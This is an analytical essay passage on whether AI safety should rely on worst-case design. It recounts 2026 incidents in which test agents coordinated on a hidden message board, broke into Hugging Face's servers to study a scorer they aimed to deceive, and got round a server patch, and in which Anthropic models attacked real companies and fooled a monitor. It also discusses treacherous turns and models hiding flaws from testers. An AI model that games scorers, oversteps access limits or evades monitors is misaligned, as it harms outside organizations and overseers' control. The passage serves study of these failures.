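Developers can also keep testing after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest queries in use and forecasting how much longer the model can run safely, which avoids the problem that test conditions differ from real use. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though he doubts this will last.

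OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such a sequence. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely while its staff use them, and adds further protections for public release. Employees may therefore already be working with a model by the time an alignment test catches a problem. This internal use may let developers see behavior that the model wouldn't show in a test, provided they can undo whatever goes wrong at that stage.

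## The July 2026 agent break-ins: what had been foreseen

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had attacked real organizations during similar tests. Both companies had studied AI misbehavior for years, and both later published detailed accounts of the incidents, so readers can check how much of what went wrong somebody had already described.

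### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

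METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board on a shared server. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

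Many of these agents had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the flag. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had never installed.

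METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and METR's staff had no time to check its work carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more than METR does.

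Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually did. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

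### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases found in a review of about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's assessment in September added a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the internet open. The models didn't have to break out of anything, and each worked alone.

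Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it realized that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually kept going, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

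In July, Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had tested that belief by editing the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

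### What somebody had already described

| What happened | Who had described it | How prepared the developer was |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursued the score instead of the task | OpenAI in 2016, and many others since | OpenAI looked for such cheating and had patched most of what it found |
| Agents coordinated without permission | Dung and Mai in 2025, METR in May 2026 | An OpenAI team had seen it, but the people handling security incidents didn't grasp its importance |
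| A test had internet access by mistake | A routine hazard in computer security | Anthropic relied mostly on the test being set up correctly |
| Models explained away signs that a target was real | Anthropic, in milder forms | Its tests had never combined the conditions that led to the incidents |

The pursuit of the score was the least surprising of these. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares the agents with the boat in the racing game. METR had reported in May that at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. OpenAI hadn't planned for how far a model would go. When it reviewed the research model's training, it found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had rewarded it, which fits the finding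 that o3 came to side with its grader.

Looking for loopholes in the scoring rule would not have prevented the attack. The rule did have a loophole, because it accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it, but that loophole was harmless. The attack happened because agents thought the rule was stricter than it was. If OpenAI had noticed the loophole and added a check on how flags were obtained, the agents would have had a real reason to attack.

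Coordination had also been on some people's lists. Dung and Mai's list of conditions included collusion, and METR's May report warned that one agent might plant bugs for others to exploit, as BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* recounts. OpenAI also had direct evidence:

- On May 12, an agent in training left a note on the shared server asking others for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
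- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board and to ExploitGym. They decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- On July 6, OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online with the known route to administrator control blocked. It restarted the tests on July 7.
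- By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same server and set up a new message board.

The last two entries are a real example of Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy. OpenAI had blocked one route, and agents that still had the same reason to look for one found another within about a day. But it was a poor test of patching, because the people who rebuilt the server were dealing with a compromised machine and didn't know they also needed to stop the agents from communicating. The message board was missing from their list of risks even though colleagues had seen it weeks earlier.

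Even the company that made the server's software did not know about the particular flaws. But security engineers expect software to contain undiscovered flaws, so OpenAI could have prepared for one without knowing what it would be.

It is harder to say whether the models' biased reasoning had been foreseen. Anthropic had seen milder versions, such as a model that justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Suspicion of a test went with worse behavior here, the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic says it had never run a hacking test that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits, though it knew about each of these conditions separately.

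The best candidate for an unknown unknown is the way agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn about the scorer. This is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score, although some reasoned that they had little left to lose. OpenAI thinks unauthorized collaboration grew out of training in which agents are supposed to work together. It also says agents adopted one another's goals, even when they had started with unrelated tasks. The earlier warnings about collusion did not obviously suggest this.

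So nearly everything that caused harm was known in theory but not guarded against. Even so, people might not have taken a forecast of it seriously. Platformer quotes Mowshowitz as writing that readers would have dismissed the events as "too on the nose" if somebody had posted them as a story. A list of risks is of limited use if its readers ignore the entries that sound far-fetched.

### Which precautions would have helped?

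The most direct solution would have been a model with no tendency to exploit the test, and some evidence suggests that training can affect this tendency. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models in it, none of which attacked. A ninth model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with loopholes, attacked in 38 percent of runs.

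However, the eight models had not come from a worst-case design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company spent about a month in the spring overhauling its training tasks and flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty. This was ordinary testing and fixing, applied to the tasks that shape a model's motives, and it left gaps. Mythos 5 attacked nobody in the Hugging Face simulation, but it did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs of a simulation based on Anthropic's own incidents. A developer that had run only the first simulation would have badly misjudged the model.

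OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that accompany its public products. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents might have been too few to get far, but all the agents could often use what one of them discovered.

A limit on the number of agents, or on how long each could work, could have served as a safety margin. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 percent among 100 agents and about 86 percent among 20,000, and the others only have to find the board and read it. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A limit would have reduced the risk from behavior that nobody had listed,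 but it would also have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to find out what the models could do with a very large budget.

A second barrier looks more promising, provided that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. OpenAI wanted to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation depended on the shared server, so both failed once agents could misuse it. Somebody could have noticed this dependence without knowing of any flaw in the server's software. In Anthropic's cases, any working barrier between the models and the internet would probably have been enough, since the models got out through internet access that was already open.

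Monitors are also barriers, and Anthropic's results show that a monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. One monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Other safeguards would have blocked the attacks in the three cases Anthropic studied closely, but testers switch them off because they would also block the hacking exercises.

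OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company expanded that monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert on June 27 had already led staff to the message board, and they let the test continue.

Better testing could have removed the impossible tasks, which seem to have triggered many of the problems. It is less clear that better testing would have revealed what the models might do, because these incidents happened during tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A developer that relies on stress-testing therefore needs to contain the model before knowing how dangerous it is.

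### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped training the research model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and removed the shared server from the environment where its agents run. In its new security design, OpenAI assumes that attackers may take over any single machine or service through a flaw nobody knows about, and uses several independent barriers to contain the damage. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

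Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a test is sealed before running it, confirm that each task has a solution, and watch the model as it works. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false statement about the test may lead a model to doubt whether anything it sees is real.

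Checking for solvable tasks and rewording instructions address problems that have already occurred. Blocking internet access by default and assuming that any one service may fail protect against whole classes of exploit, including some that nobody has listed. Both companies are also trying to train models that would behave well without barriers, which Yudkowsky says designers should attempt first. Anthropic's newer models have improved but still fall short of that goal. In the simulation where Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only when they had concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake, so these rates may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real target.

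### Two readings of the incidents

Defenders of worst-case design can say that capability gains produced failures the designers had not covered. OpenAI had chosen its controls for the threat as it then understood it, and its models later became able to find new flaws, combine them and share the results. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in "an unprecedented incident". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony if a human had carried them out.

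The other reading is that ordinary precautions against known risks were missing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on alerts that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. Anthropic likewise says that checking the connections beforehand would have helped reveal its problem sooner. On this view, the incidents resemble Circored. The damage was limited, OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and both companies learned from what went wrong.

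The second reading explains the causes better, because staff could have stopped the OpenAI test in June and a routine check could have prevented Anthropic's cases. But missing precautions don't explain everything. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so this kind of behavior can occur without a mistaken connection. Defenders can also reply that people will always neglect some known precaution. That is a fair point about organizations, but it would fit almost any accident, so critics can object that the defenders' argument can't be proved wrong.

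The claim that the harm was contained also needs qualifying. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, after other agents had taken control of part of its own research systems. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months. The investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail partly because the agents were focused on fooling a scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

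## Can the argument be proved wrong?

The July 2026 break-ins fit the argument for worst-case design, but its defenders could also have explained a summer without any. They can say that an AI's designers missed something if it misbehaves, and that if it behaves well, the exploit may not have surfaced yet or the AI may be hiding it. Critics have complained for more than ten years that no observation could count against an argument like this.

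### Danaher's comparison with theology

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's treacherous turn with how some religious philosophers, called skeptical theists, respond to the problem of evil. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. But a lot of suffering seems to serve no such good. The philosopher William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The argument is that the suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and therefore such a God probably doesn't exist. Skeptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "is". They say that people know only a small part of what is good and evil and how the two are connected, so God may have reasons that people can't grasp.

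Danaher finds the same reasoning in the debate about AI. Bostrom's critics propose keeping an AI in a sealed, simulated environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it seems harmless. Bostrom answers that a clever enough unfriendly AI would behave well until people could no longer stop it. It might fail hard tests on purpose, or let its makers destroy it because it expects them to build a similar AI with similar goals. So Bostrom also rejects the step from "seems" to "is", for the similar reason that a superior mind may have plans people can't see.

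Danaher accepts that Bostrom's argument differs from skeptical theism. Believers take God to be maximally powerful and to have created everything, neither of which is true of an AI. Skeptical theists also explain away apparent evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness. Danaher thinks the comparison holds despite these differences. He is sympathetic to people who worry about AI, and says he wants to "debug" their argument.

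The comparison matters because skeptical theism seems to have absurd consequences. Suppose a skeptical theist finds a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Obviously he should help. But if he can't tell which suffering serves a greater good, he can't tell whether helping would do more harm than good. Critics conclude that skeptical theism is wrong.

The idea of a treacherous turn affects only what people believe about AI, but Danaher thinks it also has drastic consequences. If an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, some existing system may already be doing so. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. He sees two ways to respond:

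- People can call this absurd and drop or revise the idea of a treacherous turn. On this view Bostrom is repeating David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but which everyone sensibly ignores.
- People can accept it. They should then be much more afraid than Bostrom is, shut down all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already turned. The benefits of AI would be no reason to continue, because nobody could tell whether they would last.

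Danaher concludes that the debate needs a standard for which possibilities to take seriously, and he doesn't choose a side of the dilemma. His conclusion is more useful than the dilemma, which arises only if people must either ignore a possibility or let it override everything else. Someone who thinks there is a 3 percent chance that an AI is deceiving its testers doesn't have to do either. Danaher says in a footnote that an infinitesimal risk of extinction may not deserve attention but a risk of 5 or 10 percent may.

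### The con man

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Danaher's objection with a story about a con man. Suppose a stranger offers someone a deal that is meant to give them a billion dollars on Wednesday, but would let the stranger steal ten billion from them if the stranger is a con man. On Tuesday, the person tests the stranger by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. Both a generous stranger and a con man would hand over the bills, so the bills don't show which one the stranger is.

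This is a good answer to the comparison with Hume. Nobody can suggest why the sun would rise every day for billions of years and then stop, but a con man has an obvious reason to be generous at first. The answer also weakens the comparison with theology, because there is no equally simple explanation of why a good God would need malaria. Yudkowsky doubts only one kind of inference about AI, the kind drawn from the short-term behavior of a system that may know what its testers hope to see.

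The reply therefore applies only to an AI that can work out what its testers want and has a reason to give it to them. It didn't apply to early language models, which couldn't recognize a test. Recent models often can, so the first condition now holds much more often, but that doesn't show whether they have a reason to deceive.

Yudkowsky also suggests a way to get better evidence. Developers could record an AI's thinking in a log that it can't alter, and look for its first intention to hide something, before it can hide that intention. Bostrom had already considered this and warned that an AI might quickly disguise its planning as some innocent process.

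If defenders of the argument give Bostrom's answer to every possible observation, of the AI's internal workings as well as its behavior, they have no reply to Danaher, because nothing could count as evidence of safety. Researchers can test the argument if its defenders accept that some internal evidence would be reassuring, but doing so requires good enough tools. The AuditBench experiments suggest that current tools can find some hidden flaws but can't show that a model has none.

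### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a test exactly. Let p be the probability, before the test, that an AI has a hidden flaw. Let a be the chance that a flawed AI passes and b the chance that a sound one does. After a pass,

P(flaw | pass) = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b].

If p starts at 50 percent, and flawed systems pass half the time while sound ones always pass, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.25/0.75, or 33 percent. If both always pass, the probability stays at 50 percent and the test is useless. The ratio a/b, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much a pass changes the odds. It is 1 for the con man's five-dollar bills, so they don't change the odds.

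The table shows the probability of a hidden flaw after several passes, under three assumptions about flawed systems.

| Tests passed | Each flawed system passes half the time | Half of flawed systems always pass, the rest pass half the time | All flawed systems always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 34% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that each new test gives an ordinary flawed system another chance to fail, which might not be true if the same test is run ten times.

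The middle column is probably the most realistic. Testing soon eliminates the systems with ordinary flaws, but the figure never falls below 33 percent because the systems that always pass remain. That minimum depends on how common those systems were at the start. If they made up only 1 percent of all systems, and another 49 percent had ordinary flaws, the minimum would be 1/51, or about 2 percent.

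Barnett and colleagues make a similar point with a story about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, either out of generosity or to poison everyone. The cookies aren't evidence for either motive over the other, for the same reason that the five-dollar bills aren't. People eat the cookies anyway because very few coworkers are poisoners.

So the two stories have the same likelihood ratio and differ only in the starting probability. Neither story shows whether an AI is more like a con man or a coworker. That depends on how often training produces systems with hidden aims, which can't be measured with tests that such systems would always pass. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no specific evidence of secret malice in AI systems. Since then, Højmark and colleagues have found that a late version of o3 was honest mainly when it expected honesty to score well. This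 is some evidence that training can make good behavior depend on the grader, but it isn't evidence of malice.

Bayes' rule also constrains the argument's defenders, because anyone who would worry more after an AI fails a test has to worry less after it passes. In the first example, the AI has a 75 percent chance of passing, and a pass would lower the probability of a flaw from 50 percent to 33 percent. It has a 25 percent chance of failing, and a failure would raise that probability to 100 percent. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50 percent.

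The two changes can be very unequal, though. Suppose a serious incident has a 20 percent chance of happening in a given year if the defenders are right, and a 5 percent chance if they are wrong. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the defenders are right should move to 80 percent after an incident, but only to 46 percent after a quiet year. So it is reasonable to react strongly to the break-ins and only slightly to a year without one. But four quiet years in a row should lower the figure to 33 percent, and a defender would be wrong to ignore them.

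A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* applies this rule to people who began worrying because of confident predictions that AI would reason in sophisticated ways about goals independent of its outward behavior. The commenter says these people should worry less if they learn that the predictions are so far unsubstantiated. That is correct, and they should worry more again if evidence for the predictions later appears.

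### The charge that the theory explains everything afterwards

Barnett and colleagues object to more than the treacherous turn. They criticize the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which argues that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will develop preferences very different from people's, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence. But they think a theory about how training shapes AI should predict something about current models, and that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

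Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. When such evidence appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares said that their theory had been compatible with it all along. Barnett and colleagues call this method closer to theology than to science.

The charge that the theory can't be tested is in some tension with something else Barnett and colleagues write. They say the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. If the theory does predict this, then the lack of observed plots is evidence against it, and the theory can be tested. The more consistent complaint is that the theory's defenders keep adjusting what it means, which seems fair as far as language models are concerned.

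The book's online appendix offers evidence from current models. For example, some models blackmailed people in tests, some cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behavior, since Hitler was human. They say it therefore fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives". But people have done almost every kind of bad thing, so a theory of human drives would be hard to refute too.

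S.K., a forum author who replied to the essay point by point, cites an obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed and some Claude models share, which is harder to explain as human behavior. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, because aligning an AI that had them might be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

S.K. also addresses the lack of plots. No known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Both sides should therefore expect few plots, and seeing few is weak evidence. This reasoning is logically sound, but it makes good behavior by today's models nearly worthless as evidence, and a defender who relies on it should say what evidence would be better.

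S.K. partly explains what would prove the argument wrong. According to S.K., the case for doom fails if extremely powerful AI is impossible, if developers can easily align it by testing weaker systems (for example, because they have learned to read a model's internal workings), or if alignment transfers easily from one system to the next. Researchers can already study the last two possibilities.

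S.K. also cites AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, in which developers fail to notice that one of their models is misaligned because they can't read its reasoning. AI 2027 says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. This is a good example of the argument's defenders saying in advance what would change their minds.

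Yudkowsky has also replied that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. A spectator who can't predict a single move by a strong chess program can still be sure it will beat a beginner. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour.

These examples are correct, but the theories behind them also let us predict what happens before the final outcome. The physicist can predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where it will be next week. So it is reasonable to ask the argument's defenders to predict some of what will happen before superintelligence, though not every step.

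### Does a deep theory owe anyone predictions?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, put this question to Yudkowsky in a long written conversation in 2021. They were discussing "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions by how likely they are to bring about each outcome and how much the agent wants that outcome. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to work this way, and much of his case about exploits depends on it. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

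Yudkowsky answered that consequentialism's predictions seem too obvious to impress anyone. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy orgasms. Although everyone knew this already, he argued, no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Consequentialism likewise predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it.

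Ngo replied that fitting known facts is easy, and that people have often overestimated how well the facts support an elegant theory. He said that making predictions that could turn out false is almost the only reliable protection against this mistake. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but implied that they were out of reach. He had to reason from the only two available examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings. People with limited evidence can still try to reach a conclusion, but they should be less confident in it than people with better evidence.

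Ngo also applied a version of the unknown-unknowns argument to Yudkowsky's own theory. Yudkowsky had expected AI to become powerful by improving itself, and admitted he had missed how far developers could get just by using much more computing power. He called his earlier reasoning a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo said that such an argument becomes incorrect if it assumes nothing else will turn out to matter more, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo then argued that another surprise might likewise make consequentialism less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted that more surprises were likely, but thought that counting on one to bring a particular benefit was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

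*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes a later exchange on the same question. Yudkowsky says that Ngo is confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world that led astronomers to Neptune, while probability theory is a tool for reasoning, which nobody rejects for failing to discover a planet. He says people should ask of a tool like this how closely the real thing resembles the abstraction.

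Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was precise enough to predict anything. He gave the example of the investor George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", which is about how investors' beliefs change the markets they are trying to understand. If Soros said that his theory predicted some event, Ngo wouldn't know whether it really did. He asks for advance predictions, as he might ask for a bet, to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

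Whether a trained AI resembles a consequentialist is an empirical question, and the two sides of the diamond debate disagreed about it. Yudkowsky is right that nobody tests probability theory by looking for planets, but his claim about AI needs testing even though the mathematics behind it doesn't.

Yudkowsky's example of the regulation is the human version of the nearest unblocked strategy, and OpenAI's agents behaved this way in July 2026. He deserves some credit for predicting this kind of behavior. But common sense also predicts that people will look for ways around a rule, and Thaman's hardened tests suggest that well-chosen fixes often work.

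Other predictions have gone worse. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so on any ordinary reading he was wrong. The forecast was about timing rather than exploits, but it is a reason to be wary of his confidence.

In another conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky says GPT-3's abilities are some evidence for a rival view held by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about GPT-3. So in practice Yudkowsky gives other people credit for advance predictions, even though he thinks his own theory doesn't need them.

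### Three claims that need different tests

Part of the dispute arises because the argument for worst-case design contains three claims, and people defend one when critics attack another.

The weakest claim is that some unlisted exploit exists. No observation can refute this, because any search might have missed one. A proof sometimes can, if the system is small or precisely defined, such as tic-tac-toe. For imperfect proxies, Skalse and colleagues showed that the claim is nearly always true if the AI can choose any policy. Critics can accept the claim because it doesn't imply that an AI will find the exploit or that the result will be harmful.

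A stronger claim is that new kinds of exploit keep appearing as capability grows, which makes a list of known exploits unreliable. Researchers can test this claim.

The last claim is that developers should design for the worst case. This is a policy, so it can be unwise but not false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Ordinary testing uses 2 units and leaves a 2 percent chance of disaster, for an expected total of 2 + 20 = 22. Worst-case design uses 10 units and leaves a 0.5 percent chance, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15, so it is the better choice. But ordinary testing would be better if it left less than a 1.3 percent chance of disaster. At 1 percent, for example, its total would be 12. Evidence that lowers the estimated risk of ordinary testing from 2 to 1 percent would therefore reverse the policy without proving any theory wrong.

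Defenders can also be wrong about how likely disaster is and still be right about the policy. S.K. points out that if a superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of committing genocide and an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia, building it would still be a bad idea. This is a strong reply to Barnett and colleagues, who mostly attack the claim that doom is nearly certain. But S.K. also wants the risk reduced to "negligible levels", and if no evidence could show that the risk is negligible, this policy has the same fault that Danaher found in Bostrom's reasoning.

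### What would count against the testable claim

Several results would be evidence that new kinds of exploit do not keep appearing:

- Researchers list the known kinds of exploit before a more capable model is ready, and nearly every exploit they then find in it is on the list, even after they give it new tools.
- The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exploit is of a new kind keeps falling from one generation of models to the next, and doesn't jump after a capability gain.
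- On a fixed set of tasks, stronger models use only exploits that weaker models had already used.
- A fix that blocks a whole class of exploits still works several generations later, against models that try hard to get around it.

The researchers would have to define the kinds of exploit in advance, or they could relabel a new kind as an old one. They would also need people to read a random sample of the transcripts, since automatic rules may find only the exploits that the people who wrote them knew about. Defenders of the argument would have to say how many model generations the test should cover. Otherwise they could always reply that the new exploits will appear in the next model.

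Such a test wouldn't have to be large. Suppose defenders expect 10 percent of a new model's exploits to be of new kinds, critics expect 1 percent, and an observer gives each side a 50 percent chance of being right. The researchers collect 30 independent exploits. The chance that none is of a new kind is 4 percent if the defenders are right and 74 percent if the critics are, so finding none should lower the observer's estimate of the defenders' chance to about 5 percent. Finding three should raise it to about 99 percent.

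### The record to late 2026

No benchmark described so far was designed for this test. Thaman's comes fairly close because it compares many models on the same tasks, but its detection rules can't identify a new kind of exploit.

The best evidence for the claim is exploits that depended on new abilities, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 found and decoded the answers to a test. The way agents helped each other in the July break-ins may be another new kind of exploit.

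Other evidence counts against the argument. Most well-known cases of specification gaming were familiar types of exploit in new settings, and people had already described nearly everything that caused harm in the break-ins. New types may also seem more common than they are, because people are more likely to report an exploit that surprises them.

The answer depends on how broadly a "kind" of loophole is defined. If "getting a high score by misleading the grader" is one kind, then the robot hand of 2017 and many of the cheating models of 2026 both belong to it, and new kinds are rare. If each trick is its own kind, new ones appear all the time. The record is fairly good evidence that new tricks keep appearing, but much weaker evidence that new broad classes do.

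This favors developers who can block a broad class of tricks over those who rely on a list of particular ones, because blocking a class doesn't require predicting each trick in it. But Kocher's timing attacks are a reason not to assume that all the broad classes are known.

### Can the case for iteration be proved wrong?

As stated, the opposing claim that testing and fixing will be enough is about as hard to refute as the one Barnett and colleagues criticize. They expect people to observe problems and correct them while AI passes through intermediate levels of power. Any failure that people survive fits this claim, because the survivors can call it a problem that somebody observed and then fixed. A failure that killed everyone would refute the claim, but no one would survive to observe it.

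Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about optimists in his conversation with Shah. He thinks they describe their plans so abstractly that the plans can mean whatever is convenient. Suppose somebody proposes an AI that "just helps humans". They imagine it giving people complete instructions for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is. Until they say exactly what the AI will do, they don't have to show that the same AI can be both powerful and safe. This is a fair criticism of vague plans, but developers who rely on testing can often say exactly what they will do.

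Supporters of iteration could make their case testable by claiming that serious problems first appear in mild forms, that developers notice them in time, and that the fixes still work on stronger models. A severe failure with no milder precursor would count against this claim, as would a problem that developers noticed only by luck or one that came back worse after a fix.

The evidence on precursors up to late 2026 mostly supports iteration. Barnett and colleagues predicted that the most plausible future risks would have direct precedents, such as reward hacking, in existing systems, and most of what went wrong in July had them. Developers have a worse record of noticing problems in time. OpenAI misjudged the warnings it had, and Anthropic overlooked one incident for months. Fixes have had mixed results, since newer Claude models caused severe harm in simulations much less often than Mythos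 5, but still far too often.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagree about how suddenly AI will start to reason about how to achieve goals, and researchers can measure this. Shah accepts that such reasoning is what makes AI dangerous, but expects it to develop gradually out of simpler rules of thumb. He thinks partial solutions could then be enough for a while. For example, an AI that only proposes plans can cause a catastrophe only if its plans are so complicated that the people carrying them out don't see where they lead. According to Shah, Yudkowsky expects a sharper change between an AI that follows many rules of thumb and one that really plans.

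If models keep getting smoothly better at making and carrying out long plans, that is evidence for Shah's view, while a sudden jump would be evidence for Yudkowsky's. A smooth record wouldn't rule out a later jump, but the longer it lasted, the less likely a jump should seem to anyone who had expected one by then.
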